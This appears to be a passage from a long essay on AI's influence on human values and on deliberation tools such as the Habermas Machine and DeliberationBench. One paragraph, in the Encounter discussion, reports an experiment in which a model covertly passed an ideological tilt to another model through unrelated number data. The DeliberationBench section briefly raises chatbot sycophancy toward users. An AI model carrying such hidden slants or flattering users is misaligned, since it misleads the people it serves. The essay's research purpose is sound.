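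Applying Gorin's idea also requires deciding which reasons count. It is fairly clear what would justify an operation, but much less clear what would justify giving digital minds the vote. People who disagree about what would justify it will also disagree about whether an AI's argument for it tracks reasons, so the test is hardest to apply to the deferred questions.

Even so, the test gives sensible results in easier cases. A father who praises his two-year-old for sharing can't reason with her yet, but he has a good reason to want her to share, and would stop if it did her harm. A ministry that teaches children to hate a neighboring country because this keeps the government popular has no such justification. Like the theories of autonomy, this test separates better influence from worse, and humans and AI systems are capable of both.

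Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature that made people suspicious and asking whether that feature is bad. Critics of AI influence point to at least six such features.

### Six features of AI influence

The first is personal tailoring. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* calls AI persuasion "qualitatively different" from propaganda or marketing, partly because human persuaders can draw only on their own cultural knowledge, while AI can use vast databases to tailor its approach to an individual. But priests, salesmen and charismatic leaders have always adjusted their words to the listener, and a village priest probably knew more about his parishioners than a chatbot knows about most users. Doing this for millions of people is new, since propagandists had to print the same poster for everyone.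 That is a difference of degree, and so far a modest one, because tailoring added very little in the largest political experiments.

Advertising is the nearest precedent for optimisation, which means adjusting a message according to people's measured responses. A century ago, advertisers were already printing codes on mail-order coupons to learn which version of an advertisement sold more. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the consumer to someone whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts, then kitchenware, then chamber pots. Michael Phillips later collected extensive evidence that critics like Galbraith vastly overestimate advertising's power, which is a reason for caution about similar claims about AI.

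Still, a copywriter tests a few slogans for one product, while AI training can adjust what a system says on every subject. It can also change people's values unintentionally. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, an AI that optimises messages about vaccines also changes how people feel about medical authority and collective responsibility. Yet even this has a precedent, since some ideas and practices have always spread by exploiting human weaknesses, as *Gradual Disempowerment* points out. A sect that happened on a frightening sermon would keep more members and preach it again, whether or not anyone knew why it worked. This too is a difference of degree, but it is large because AI training does in weeks what might take a sect generations.

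State schooling is the best comparison for a few sources influencing very many people. In some countries, one ministry decides what schools teach nearly every child about the nation's past. But those children also learn from their parents, and neighboring countries have their own ministries. Only a few corporations and states can afford to build the most advanced AI models, and the same few could become tutor, adviser and editor to most of the world. Concentration is a matter of degree, but the last few percent matter most. If a system reaches 90% of people, the other 10% can still show them what it is like to think differently, which is no longer possible once the system reaches everyone.

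Speed is also a difference of degree, and propaganda has sometimes worked very fast. In 1966, within months of the start of China's Cultural Revolution, students were denouncing and beating their teachers. No one has measured an AI effect on values that was nearly as fast. When norms change over fifty years, people who remember the old ones can say what has been lost, and people who dislike the new ones can organise against them. If norms changed quickly while value questions were deferred, people would have less time to do either.

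Hidden aims also have a long history. The British magazine *Encounter*, founded in 1953, published many leading writers while the CIA secretly helped to fund it, and most readers did not know until the press reported it in the 1960s. A chatbot with secret instructions to favor a policy would be the same kind of influence. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* describes a stranger possibility, found in an experiment by Cloud and colleagues. A model with a particular preference or ideological tilt passed it on to a second model trained only on the first model's output in an unrelated form, such as sequences of numbers, even when the data was filtered. A company could therefore sell an assistant with a slant that nobody there knew about.

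Some people knew *Encounter*'s secret and could reveal it, but if an AI had a slant that nobody had put there, no one would have a secret to reveal. This distinguishes AI influence from propaganda, but less so from tradition, because parents often pass on prejudices without knowing they have them.

The closest thing to a difference in kind is that the AI doesn't change in return. When two people argue, either may change their mind, and even parents and missionaries sometimes change their views because of the people they teach. A chatbot can concede a point, but apart from any notes it keeps about the user, the underlying model stays the same until its developer retrains it. Books don't change either, but they can't answer objections. The nearest human equivalent is a charismatic leader who talks with followers but never learns from them, and no such leader could hold millions of conversations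 at once.

Even this difference isn't clearly bad in itself. An old judge whose students have never changed her mind may be an excellent teacher. Over several years, retraining also moves the model toward its users, though more slowly than they move toward it. As in the earlier worked example, the slower side then has more influence, but the same would be true of a church that changes slowly.

### If it is only a matter of degree

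A difference of degree can be enough to justify concern. A company with 95% of a market may behave just like a company with 10%, but many governments regulate it differently because its customers have few alternatives. AI influence could likewise deserve special treatment without being a new kind of influence. Making that case would require evidence of how large the influence is, not only a description of how it works.

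Ordinary culture can change values substantially. In the United States, support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter of adults in the mid-1990s to about 70% in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. No experiment with AI has produced a lasting change in values on that scale. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, but their experiment had no human persuader, and in the longest follow-up of political persuasion, the effects of both AI and human influence faded.

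But these experiments tested brief conversations or a few weeks of use, while it took decades of films, sermons, court cases and family arguments to change American opinion about marriage. A fair comparison would follow people over a similar period. For example, researchers could track users of different companies' assistants for ten years and see whether their values moved apart in the directions the assistants leaned. They could then tell the participants the results and ask whether they minded.

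Anyone who likens AI influence to the way culture has always shaped people is assuming that the two are similar in size. Past influences left room for disagreement partly because they competed with each other, worked slowly and had to pass through people who could object. Those limits are much of the reason a devout upbringing or a patriotic school seldom settled what a whole society believed. If AI weakened all of them at once, people's past success in coping with priests and advertisers would not be good evidence that they could cope with AI.

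## Could later reflection undo what happened in the interim?

Even a large change in people's values during the interim would matter less if later reflection could reverse it. Supporters of deferral can point out that good reflection includes looking for one's own mistakes. The man whose assistant always presented family obligations as burdens might read through his old conversations, notice the pattern and decide that he does want to live near his parents. If people couldn't do this alone, an AI using something like coherent extrapolated volition might work out what they would want if they understood how the interim had changed them.

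Later reflection could plausibly undo the change in simple cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she realised that she had taken it up to impress a friend. Learning that one fact is enough to correct her. But suppose a man reads his old conversations with an AI assistant and feels grateful that it freed him from guilt. He now knows everything that happened, and his values stay as they are. More information won't settle whether he is right to be grateful.

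### Keeping bad influences out

Another hope is to protect the reflection itself, so that people could think in good conditions whatever had happened in the interim. In an online discussion of the long reflection, a commenter known as steven0461 argued that anyone able to do this wouldn't need the reflection. Whoever kept the world stable would have to block the influences that spoil people's thinking and let through the ones that improve it, and an intelligence that could tell these apart would already understand human values well enough to calculate most of the answer directly.

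The commenter's example was someone who has less say in public debate because he hates posting on Facebook. If the authority compensates for every such unfairness, it effectively chooses the result for people. If it doesn't, an accident of this kind may decide the long-term future.

The argument is stronger against perfect protection than against partial protection. A court can dismiss a bribed juror without knowing what the verdict should be, and similar rules could keep threats and fraud out of a long reflection. But while people agree that bribes corrupt a trial, they disagree about whether an assistant corrupts its users by always giving a little more weight to freedom than to duty. Simple rules would therefore protect least against slow influences, which are the most likely kind in the interim.

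Another participant suggested guiding the process from the start by predicting what people would eventually decide. This is circular for the reason Arbital's entry gives, since the guidance would influence what they decide.

### Carlsmith's doubts about idealised values

Carlsmith discusses this circularity and two other problems in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), where he examines the view that a person's idealised values determine what is valuable for her. He had long thought that something like this view was probably right.

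He compares people with an imaginary robot programmed with the goal of making paperclips. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and then check that it still had that goal. People have no programmed goal, only a jumble of desires, habits and intuitions. Idealisation is meant to turn this jumble into a coherent set of values, so there is no earlier coherent set to test the result against.

Someone therefore has to choose the right process, and Carlsmith considers three ways to do so. The first is to rely on facts about the world, but even someone who knew everything would still have to decide how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple principle. The second is to rely on a person's present opinions about how to reflect, but these may conflict or be mistaken. The third is to rely on the opinions she would have after idealisation. Those would be better, but using them is circular,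 like using the best voting procedure to choose the best voting procedure. Many bad processes, including skilled brainwashing, would also lead people to approve of the process they had gone through.

This problem would be acute for people changed by AI, because their standards for good reflection may have changed too. Suppose that after decades of using AI assistants, people believe that thinking well means reading a balanced summary and deciding before they get upset, whereas their grandparents believed that anyone who wasn't upset by an injustice hadn't understood it. Each generation would conclude, by its own standards, that it reflects well.

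One response to Carlsmith's essay proposed improving oneself in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. Carlsmith thought this reasonable, and it guards against a single disastrous change. But people could also approve each step of a slow drift in the interim, as the man with the assistant probably approved of every small change in his priorities.

The second problem is indeterminacy. The values someone reaches through reflection may depend on which books she reads first or whom she happens to meet. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, regularly turns its readers into egoists. If she reads it, she will be glad she did. The facts don't seem to settle whether her ideal self should read it. By the end of the interim, everyone would have had many experiences like reading that novel, often without choosing them.

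Indeterminacy also slightly weakens the case against deferral. If reflection never had a single correct conclusion, AI can't have led people away from it, though AI could still determine which of many possible conclusions they reached. Carlsmith adds that a person's possible ideal selves would probably agree about much. For example, hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. So reflection might well correct the worst distortions, even if it couldn't settle a choice between two ideals that both seem reasonable.

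The third problem is passivity. Suppose a woman always tries to do what her fully informed self would do, and then she becomes fully informed. When she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her situation, which is no help. Carlsmith concludes that people have to make some of their values by choosing them. They can treat their imagined ideal selves as advisers without having to obey them. When a friend worried that his ideal self might resemble the Harry Potter villain Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that he could reject that self.

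If Carlsmith is right about this, weakened deliberative capacity is harder to repair than changed values. The councillor who spent ten years asking an assistant what fairness requires would be tempted to treat an extrapolation of her values as one more verdict, even though no calculation could make the remaining choice for her.

Carlsmith also imagines an ideal version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, that wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It says the patterns are "kind of like happiness", though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

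The same uncertainty would make corruption hard to recognise. If someone from the 2020s could see what people wanted after the interim and found it repellent, this wouldn't show that AI had corrupted those people, because the results of excellent reflection might look just as strange.

### Would reflection bring people together?

If people with different starting points would reach the same values through reflection, later reflection would eventually undo a shift during the interim. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that people would converge this way in *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They note that people today have done very little moral reflection, so their values could diverge much further, just as two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together but may be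 very far apart after 100 miles.

A footnote turns this into a simple model. Each person's view is a point on a plane that moves at random, and everyone starts at the same point. The variance of each coordinate grows in proportion to time, so the expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time. The difference between two independent walkers has twice the variance, which makes the expected distance between them √2 times as large. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 after one unit of time, the distances are:

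| Time spent reflecting | Expected distance from the start | Expected distance between two people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.51 | 3.54 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 17.7 |
| 10,000 | 125 | 177 |

Four times as much reflection doubles the distances. One can extend the model to the interim by supposing that AI moves a woman's starting point 10 units east. Her later steps are as likely to go west as east, so on average she will end up 10 units east of where she would otherwise have been, however long she reflects. Her random wandering will eventually be much larger than 10 units, which makes the shift harder to detect.

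The result changes if something pulls everyone toward the same point. If that pull closes 1% of the remaining distance each year, 3.7 of the 10 units would be left after a century and less than 0.1 after 500 years. So in this model, time alone doesn't undo what happened in the interim. Undoing it also requires a pull, which might come from strong arguments, shared experience or moral truths that people can discover.

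The random walk is a simplified illustration that leaves out how people argue with each other. A somewhat more realistic model suggests that reasoning exerts some pull on people's views. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated a method in which a thinker adjusts her judgments about cases and her general principles until they fit together. For example, she may think it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but also accept a principle that forbids killing one person to save five. She has to give up either the judgment or the principle, and her choice affects which views she ends up with.

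Freivogel compared pairs of simulated thinkers with different starting judgments, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments. Reflection increased agreement but didn't lead to one shared answer. The conditions favored agreement, because both thinkers in a pair had the same arguments available and weighed them in the same way, which might not be true of people who had spent the interim with different assistants. The method also gave 10% of its weight to staying close to the starting judgments, so a thinker who got those judgments from an AI would have some reason to keep them.

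Past moral progress could be evidence of a stronger pull, but Forethought warns against relying on it. People judge history by the values it gave them, so it seems to lead toward those values. Forethought borrows an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which everyone on a beach at sunset sees the line of light on the water pointing straight at them. Liberal values may have spread because they suited industrial economies, or because the countries that held them won wars. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a revelation, but this came after intense pressure from the US government.

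*On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar 2024) describes how decades of parliamentary debates, pamphlets and public meetings convinced many in Britain, including fierce opponents of abolition, that slavery was evil. But the same process may not work for the deferred questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that much past progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

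They also argue that ethics has many "free parameters", details that people could fill in differently without making any error of fact or logic. Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible would have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it and what kinds of brain produce it most efficiently. Methods of reflection have free parameters too, such as how far someone may move from her original views. Few people now have firm opinions about any of this, so an assistant might shape people's views without much resistance.

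The essay uses "blockers" for things that could prevent a very good future even if reflection would otherwise lead people to the right values. Extinction and early lock-in are two examples. Competition might also decide the future, so that humanity never chooses it. False beliefs might also spread widely because they are catchy and discourage people from questioning them. The interim could produce such a belief, for example that only a fool would argue with an assistant.

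Even if an extrapolation of people's values were correct, the people it was meant to help would still have to be persuaded of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare persuading them to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. They also note that politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their aims, not whether the aims are wrong.

They are more hopeful about a future in which only some people reach the right values and bargain with everyone else. For example, one group might shape the Milky Way while another shapes the remaining galaxies. The minority could be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today, though it would need enough power to bargain. If they are right, not everyone would have to recover from what happened in the interim, and an influence that reached everyone would be much more dangerous than a stronger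 one that missed a few communities.

### Whose values should an extrapolation start from?

An AI that extrapolates values needs some people to start from. Choosing them is like deciding which version of a single user should count, but for humanity as a whole. There are at least three options.

An extrapolation could start from people's values before AI changed them, such as those found in surveys, books and other records from the 2020s. Companies would then gain no influence over the result by changing people later. But the extrapolation could preserve that decade's moral errors, a problem Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". The therapy chatbot that kept encouraging its client's old habits of thought had the same problem. No one knows which beliefs of the 2020s are errors. By 2025, for example, most people accepted factory farms, which were killing over 70 billion land animals a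 year.

This drawback is smaller if the 2020s are only a starting point for extrapolation, which might correct that decade's errors. But anyone who expects this has some reason to expect extrapolation to correct the interim's errors too. The records would also contain little about digital minds, and people born later might ask why their own values didn't count.

Starting from the values of **people at the end of the interim** would include whatever they have really learned, and it would respect those who have to live with the result. But it would also reward influence. If a company had spent thirty years nudging its users toward a certain ideal, that ideal would be built into the starting point, and the users might be happy about it.

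MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI could eventually run billions of simulated reflections for each person, with different starting points and methods. One could compare the results for people before AI, people after the interim, users of different assistants and people who had never used one. If the results agreed, the interim probably made little difference, and any disagreements would at least show where it might have mattered.

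But someone would have to choose which starting points to include and how much each should count. Including the values of 1800 would give slaveholders a say, and excluding those values would assume an answer to a moral question. All the starting points might also share an error. Coherent extrapolated volition would probably have fewer shared wishes to act on if it included a wider range of people. Comparing many starting points therefore seems more useful for detecting damage than for deciding what to do about it.

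### How reliable is reflection?

All of this assumes that reflection usually improves people's views. Ambardekar examines an objection from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, who cites psychology experiments to argue that reflection is much less reliable than philosophers suppose.

Kornblith argues, in part, that people often don't know why they believe or prefer things. In one experiment, people choosing among stockings in a row picked the pair at the right-hand end four times as often as the pair at the left. When asked why, they mentioned the knit or the workmanship. Similarly, the man who moved away from his parents would probably explain it by his job or the cost of housing, and never think of his assistant. Kornblith also cites evidence that people who examine their own beliefs mostly find reasons to keep them, and he describes much reflection as little more than "self-congratulation".

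Ambardekar accepts the experiments for the sake of argument but not the conclusion. He imagines a detective who suspects a butler out of prejudice. The detective can correct his mistake without discovering his prejudice, by going back over the evidence and seeing that a businessman planted it to frame the butler. Similarly, the man could reconsider whether he should live near his parents without knowing what had changed his mind. But the man's case is harder because he has to weigh how burdensome his family feels to him, and the assistant changed that feeling, whereas the detective's prejudice didn't alter the evidence.

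Ambardekar's main reply is that Kornblith's evidence concerns people reflecting alone. People are much better at finding faults in other people's arguments than in their own. In one study, researchers tricked participants into thinking that arguments they had written were someone else's, and more than half of those fooled rejected their own arguments. On a test of three short puzzles, 83% of people working alone got at least one wrong, but nobody working in a group of three or more did.

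People can recognise the answer to a puzzle once someone explains it, which is less true of answers in ethics. Ambardekar doesn't claim to have shown that group reflection is reliable overall, and he notes that very deep disagreement can make people more stubborn. His reply also depends on groups having members who think differently and will say so, which could stop being true in the interim. If the members had all taken their views from the same assistant, they would probably miss the same mistakes.

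Thinking longer may not help much by itself. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments with more than 1,800 people. In one case, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to be right. Most philosophers say that she doesn't know the time, but many other people say that she does. The researchers tried to make people think harder by imposing a delay of 40 to 60 seconds, offering double pay for the right answer, asking for reasons or setting a mathematical puzzle first. Of 18 comparisons with people who answered without these measures, only two showed any sign of a difference, and in both the answers shifted away from the philosophers' view.

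These experiments are weak evidence about a long reflection. The cases concerned knowledge and language, not ethics, and participants considered them alone. A minute's pause is also very different from a century of debate. But the results count against the idea that slowing people down is enough to improve their judgments. If people came out of the interim with distorted values, they would probably need new arguments, new experiences or other people to correct them.

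### Moral realism and its alternatives

How bad the damage would be depends partly on whether there are moral truths. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. For them, reflection is like reading a watch, and a new battery makes the watch more reliable because there is a correct time for it to show. The philosopher David Enoch uses this comparison to argue that idealising people's desires makes little sense if those desires determine what is good, just as no one would have a reason to fix a watch if its reading determined the time.

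A realist should judge a change in values by whether it brings people closer to the truth. Since people in the 2020s are probably wrong about a lot, AI's influence might help. Losing deliberative capacity is more clearly harmful, because it would make people worse at finding the truth from any starting point. If they kept that capacity, they might gradually reason their way back toward the truth, however their values had changed in the interim. But MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people may learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it because it would be inconvenient. So a realist should also ask whether the interim has made people less willing to act on unwelcome conclusions.

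Many anti-realists are subjectivists, who think that what is good depends on people's own attitudes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends them against Enoch with the example of someone testing which ice cream she likes best. She has a good reason to cleanse her palate between flavors, which is to find out what each is really like, even though her own liking settles the answer. Sobel's argument concerns what is good for a person, not morality in general.

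On this view, some effects of the interim would still be mistakes. If the assistant gave the man a false picture of life near his parents, he could correct it by finding out what that life is like. But if the assistant changed what he enjoys and cares about, a fair test would only confirm his new tastes. A subjectivist should therefore expect many changes in values to be permanent, because there would be no independent truth to lead people back to their earlier values. People today might have good reason to prevent such a change even though those who had gone through it would have no reason to reverse it.

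MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that anyone confused by the dispute about realism ask instead whether humans, aliens and AI systems would all reach the same moral views if they reflected in good conditions. If they would, people shaped by AI would probably reach those views too. If agreement depends on having similar starting points, even a moderate shift during the interim could leave people with ideals they would never otherwise have reached.

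## Can AI make people better at moral reflection?

AI could also better prepare people for the deferred questions. People reason better when someone challenges them, but few have a patient, well-informed opponent available whenever they want one. A chatbot could be that opponent for almost anyone. AI could also help thousands of people discuss a question together, which is hard to do in person. And it can correct some false beliefs, as it did for people who believed conspiracy theories.

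Whether AI would also make people better at judging for themselves depends largely on how the assistant works.

### Four kinds of assistant

Suppose Farah has lent her brother money three times, and he has asked again. She believes families should help each other, but she suspects he is gambling.

A **Socratic assistant** would mostly ask questions. What does she know about the gambling, and what is she assuming? Would she lend to a friend who had behaved the same way? How would her brother describe the situation? The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an assistant like this in 2020, arguing that people improve their moral skills by taking an active part in the reasoning.

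An **adviser that applies the user's own principles** would give Farah an answer. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed such an "artificial moral adviser" in 2018. Farah would tell it what she cares about, and it would gather the facts, warn her if she was inconsistent and recommend the option that best fitted her principles. They modelled it on the "ideal observer" of moral philosophy, an imaginary judge who is well informed, consistent and free of passing moods. But their adviser starts from each user's values instead of a single correct set.

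Such an adviser should be less likely to replace Farah's values with a company's. But it has to interpret "families should help each other", and its interpretation may determine whether she lends the money. It also closely resembles the assistant the town councillor came to depend on.

A **mediator** would hear from Farah and her brother and look for an arrangement they could both accept, such as paying his rent directly.

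A **mapping tool** would draw Farah's reasoning as a diagram. "I shouldn't lend him money" might go at the top, with "he will gamble it away" below it as a reason and "he has been in treatment since March" attached as an objection. She could see that her conclusion depends on something she hasn't checked. Language models can draw such a map from an ordinary conversation, but they also select what it includes, and a tidy diagram may discourage her from looking for what is missing.

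### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose theory of democracy centres on the free exchange of reasons. One language model writes statements, and another predicts how much each person will agree with them. The process has six steps.

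1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. The first model drafts many candidate statements, perhaps 32, that try to express the group's common ground.
3. The second model uses each person's written opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the group the winner or a few of the top candidates. In the experiments, participants then ranked these themselves.
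5. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to draft revised statements, which go through the same selection. Participants finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The count can favor a compromise. Suppose there are five people and three candidate statements: A would lower the voting age for all elections, B would lower it for local elections first, and C would leave it at 18.

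| Number of people | Predicted first choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

Only one person puts B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two. The Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes that the Habermas Machine can use, always picks the option that beats every other, if one exists. When Tessler and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, they found that this simulated election contributed most to its success.

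The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share who preferred the AI's at just over 56%, a modest lead over an even split. The AI also worked in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. The statements it revised after reading the critiques won more approval than the originals and gave minority views somewhat more weight than their share of the group. Groups were less divided after the process than before.

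### Agreement without conversation

Participants in these experiments never talked to each other. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that this makes it odd to call the process deliberation. The researchers measured agreement but not whether people came to trust or respect their opponents, so a group might have found wording that everyone could accept without addressing the underlying disagreement. Sætra also worries that people who see an AI's statements as neutral will examine them less critically.

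Others object to aiming for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never thought deliberation should be designed to produce consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who points out that every technical choice, including how to combine the rankings, builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that AI engineers tend to favor efficient ways of adding up beliefs people already hold.

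That complaint is especially relevant to deferral because the Habermas Machine looks for the statement that people are most likely to endorse, which may not be the one with the best reasons behind it. If all five people had spent years with assistants that leaned toward personal freedom, the machine would probably report that lean as common ground. Still, a fair statement of what a group agrees on could be useful if the group treats it as the start of an argument rather than the conclusion.

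### Comparing AI with a fair process

Judging whether AI improves people's opinions usually requires knowing which opinions are better. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to avoid that judgement in *DeliberationBench* by comparing AI's influence with that of Deliberative Polls. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then take the survey again.

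People who disagree about taxes might still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. So it would be some reassurance about the AI if conversations with it moved opinions in the same direction as the polls did, and a sign that something may be wrong if they moved opinions in the opposite direction.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls.

| Poll | Participants | Subjects |
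|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emission targets and energy sources |
| Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Voting rules |
| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave |

They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the rest talked to it about travel. The models' only instruction in the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker, so they weren't asked to persuade anyone. These conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

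About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US policy and 1.30 points on chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, including the small changes people make whenever they answer a question twice.

The main comparison used the average change on each proposal. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after AI conversations, and those that had lost support tended to lose it. The link was statistically significant for both US policy (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01), and the researchers found no such link among people who had talked about travel. A match this close would be unlikely if there were no real link, but the p-values don't measure how strong the link is. Hewitt and colleagues say that random noise in both sets of results probably makes the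 link look weaker than it is.

The polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations didn't narrow it. Participants' opinions also became slightly more spread out after they talked to AI, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot is more likely to agree with a user than a stranger from the other party is, but they didn't test this.

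The six models influenced people in very similar ways, even though participants liked some of them much more than others. For these topics and short conversations, the choice of company made little difference, which bears on the worry that humanity's eventual values might depend on which company's assistant people had used. But if all the models share a slant, switching between them would not help anyone escape it.

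### What the benchmark would miss

Suppose average support for a carbon tax rises from 5 to 6 in a Deliberative Poll because people have asked experts what it would cost poor households. It might rise by the same amount among chatbot users who took the AI's word that the tax was sensible. *DeliberationBench* would score both results equally, although the chatbot users had learned very little. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who also wrote *DeliberationBench*, accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness.

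Averages can also hide who changed their minds. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose measuring how far deliberation reshuffles people's relative positions. Imagine three people who rate a proposal 2, 4 and 6. If each moves up by one point, they end at 3, 5 and 7, in the same order as before. If they end at 6, 4 and 5 instead, the proposal's firmest opponent has become its firmest supporter. The group has clearly rethought more in the second case, though the average rises from 4 to 5 in both.

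The polls are an imperfect standard too. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and another random sample of citizens might have reached different conclusions. An AI could also do better than a poll by telling people an important fact that the organisers had left out. For these reasons, the researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls, and would worry mainly about a model whose influence was unrelated or opposed to the poll results. Few people have deliberated carefully about deferred questions such as whether digital minds may own property or how many people should exist, so there would be no trustworthy earlier result to compare with.

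### Training an ability or replacing it

The benchmark measures what opinions people end up with, but not whether they have become better at forming them. The scientist David Krakauer distinguishes mental tools by whether they improve the user's own ability. A complementary tool strengthens that ability. For example, people who learn arithmetic on an abacus can later do it in their heads. A competitive tool does the work for the user, whose ability may then decline.

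DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* applies this distinction to citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study an issue and make recommendations. DemocracyNext, which promotes such assemblies, lists seven abilities that deliberation requires and compares them to muscles that weaken without exercise. The following are some of its examples for four of these abilities.

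| Ability | AI that might train it | AI that might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection: examining one's own values | Asks people to explain their views before a meeting | Predicts their views from their age, income and other data |
| Reasoning: weighing evidence and expertise | Sorts citizens' questions so that experts can answer the main ones | Weighs the competing arguments for them |
| Dialogue: listening and giving reasons | Asks a speaker what experience lies behind her view | Turns her rough notes into a polished speech |
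| Vulnerability: facing discomfort and conflict | Points out a serious objection that the group has ignored | Softens harsh remarks before anyone reads them |

The other three are collaboration (moving from individual opinions to a shared judgment), imagination (picturing alternatives in enough detail to discuss them) and facilitation (guiding a discussion so that everyone can take part).

Some uses of AI, such as translation and scheduling, involve no loss because they save time without doing any of the participants' thinking. A summary does some thinking that participants could have done, but it may be worth having if it lets more people take part. DemocracyNext objects most to systems that take over the deliberation itself. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI representatives deliberate on behalf of their users, because even AI-mediated discussion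 takes up a lot of people's time. Its users might get a good decision with hardly any practice at deliberating.

Most of these classifications are informed guesses. DemocracyNext admits that researchers haven't tested many of the tools, and that the same tool may train an ability in one setting and replace it in another. Aoyama, who helped develop a reflection tool that Japanese assemblies have used, warns of "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), in which the system gives people a neat version of their views and they mistake it for their own. This can happen even with a tool that only asks questions.

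A Socratic assistant also gives the user practice in answering questions but not in thinking of them, which is part of reflection too. Farah might get better at explaining her reasons and still never learn to ask, unprompted, how her brother sees things. This could matter a good deal for the deferred questions, where people may go wrong by failing to notice that there is a question.

### After the assistant is gone

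Krakauer's distinction suggests testing people after taking the tool away. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, a study of 1,173 Americans. Each person read about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work in order to receive Medicaid (public health insurance), or letting police use live facial recognition in public. Then, for seven minutes, some discussed their views with a Socratic chatbot, some answered similar questions in writing, and some watched an unrelated video. Afterward, they discussed the policy by text in groups of three, without AI.

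The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral, keep its replies to two or three sentences and help people separate what they knew from what they assumed. It also asked them to consider how an opponent might reason. The researchers scored the discussions on features such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Someone who wrote only "I'm against it" scored low, while a person who conceded that facial recognition had advantages, but argued that police could get them by searching recordings with a warrant, scored high.

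Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed about the policy.

Opinions moved by about the same amount overall in all three conditions, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, so the chatbot doesn't seem to have steered people further than ordinary discussion did. But some of the change came earlier with the chatbot, since 30% of its users had changed their rating before the group discussion began, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video.

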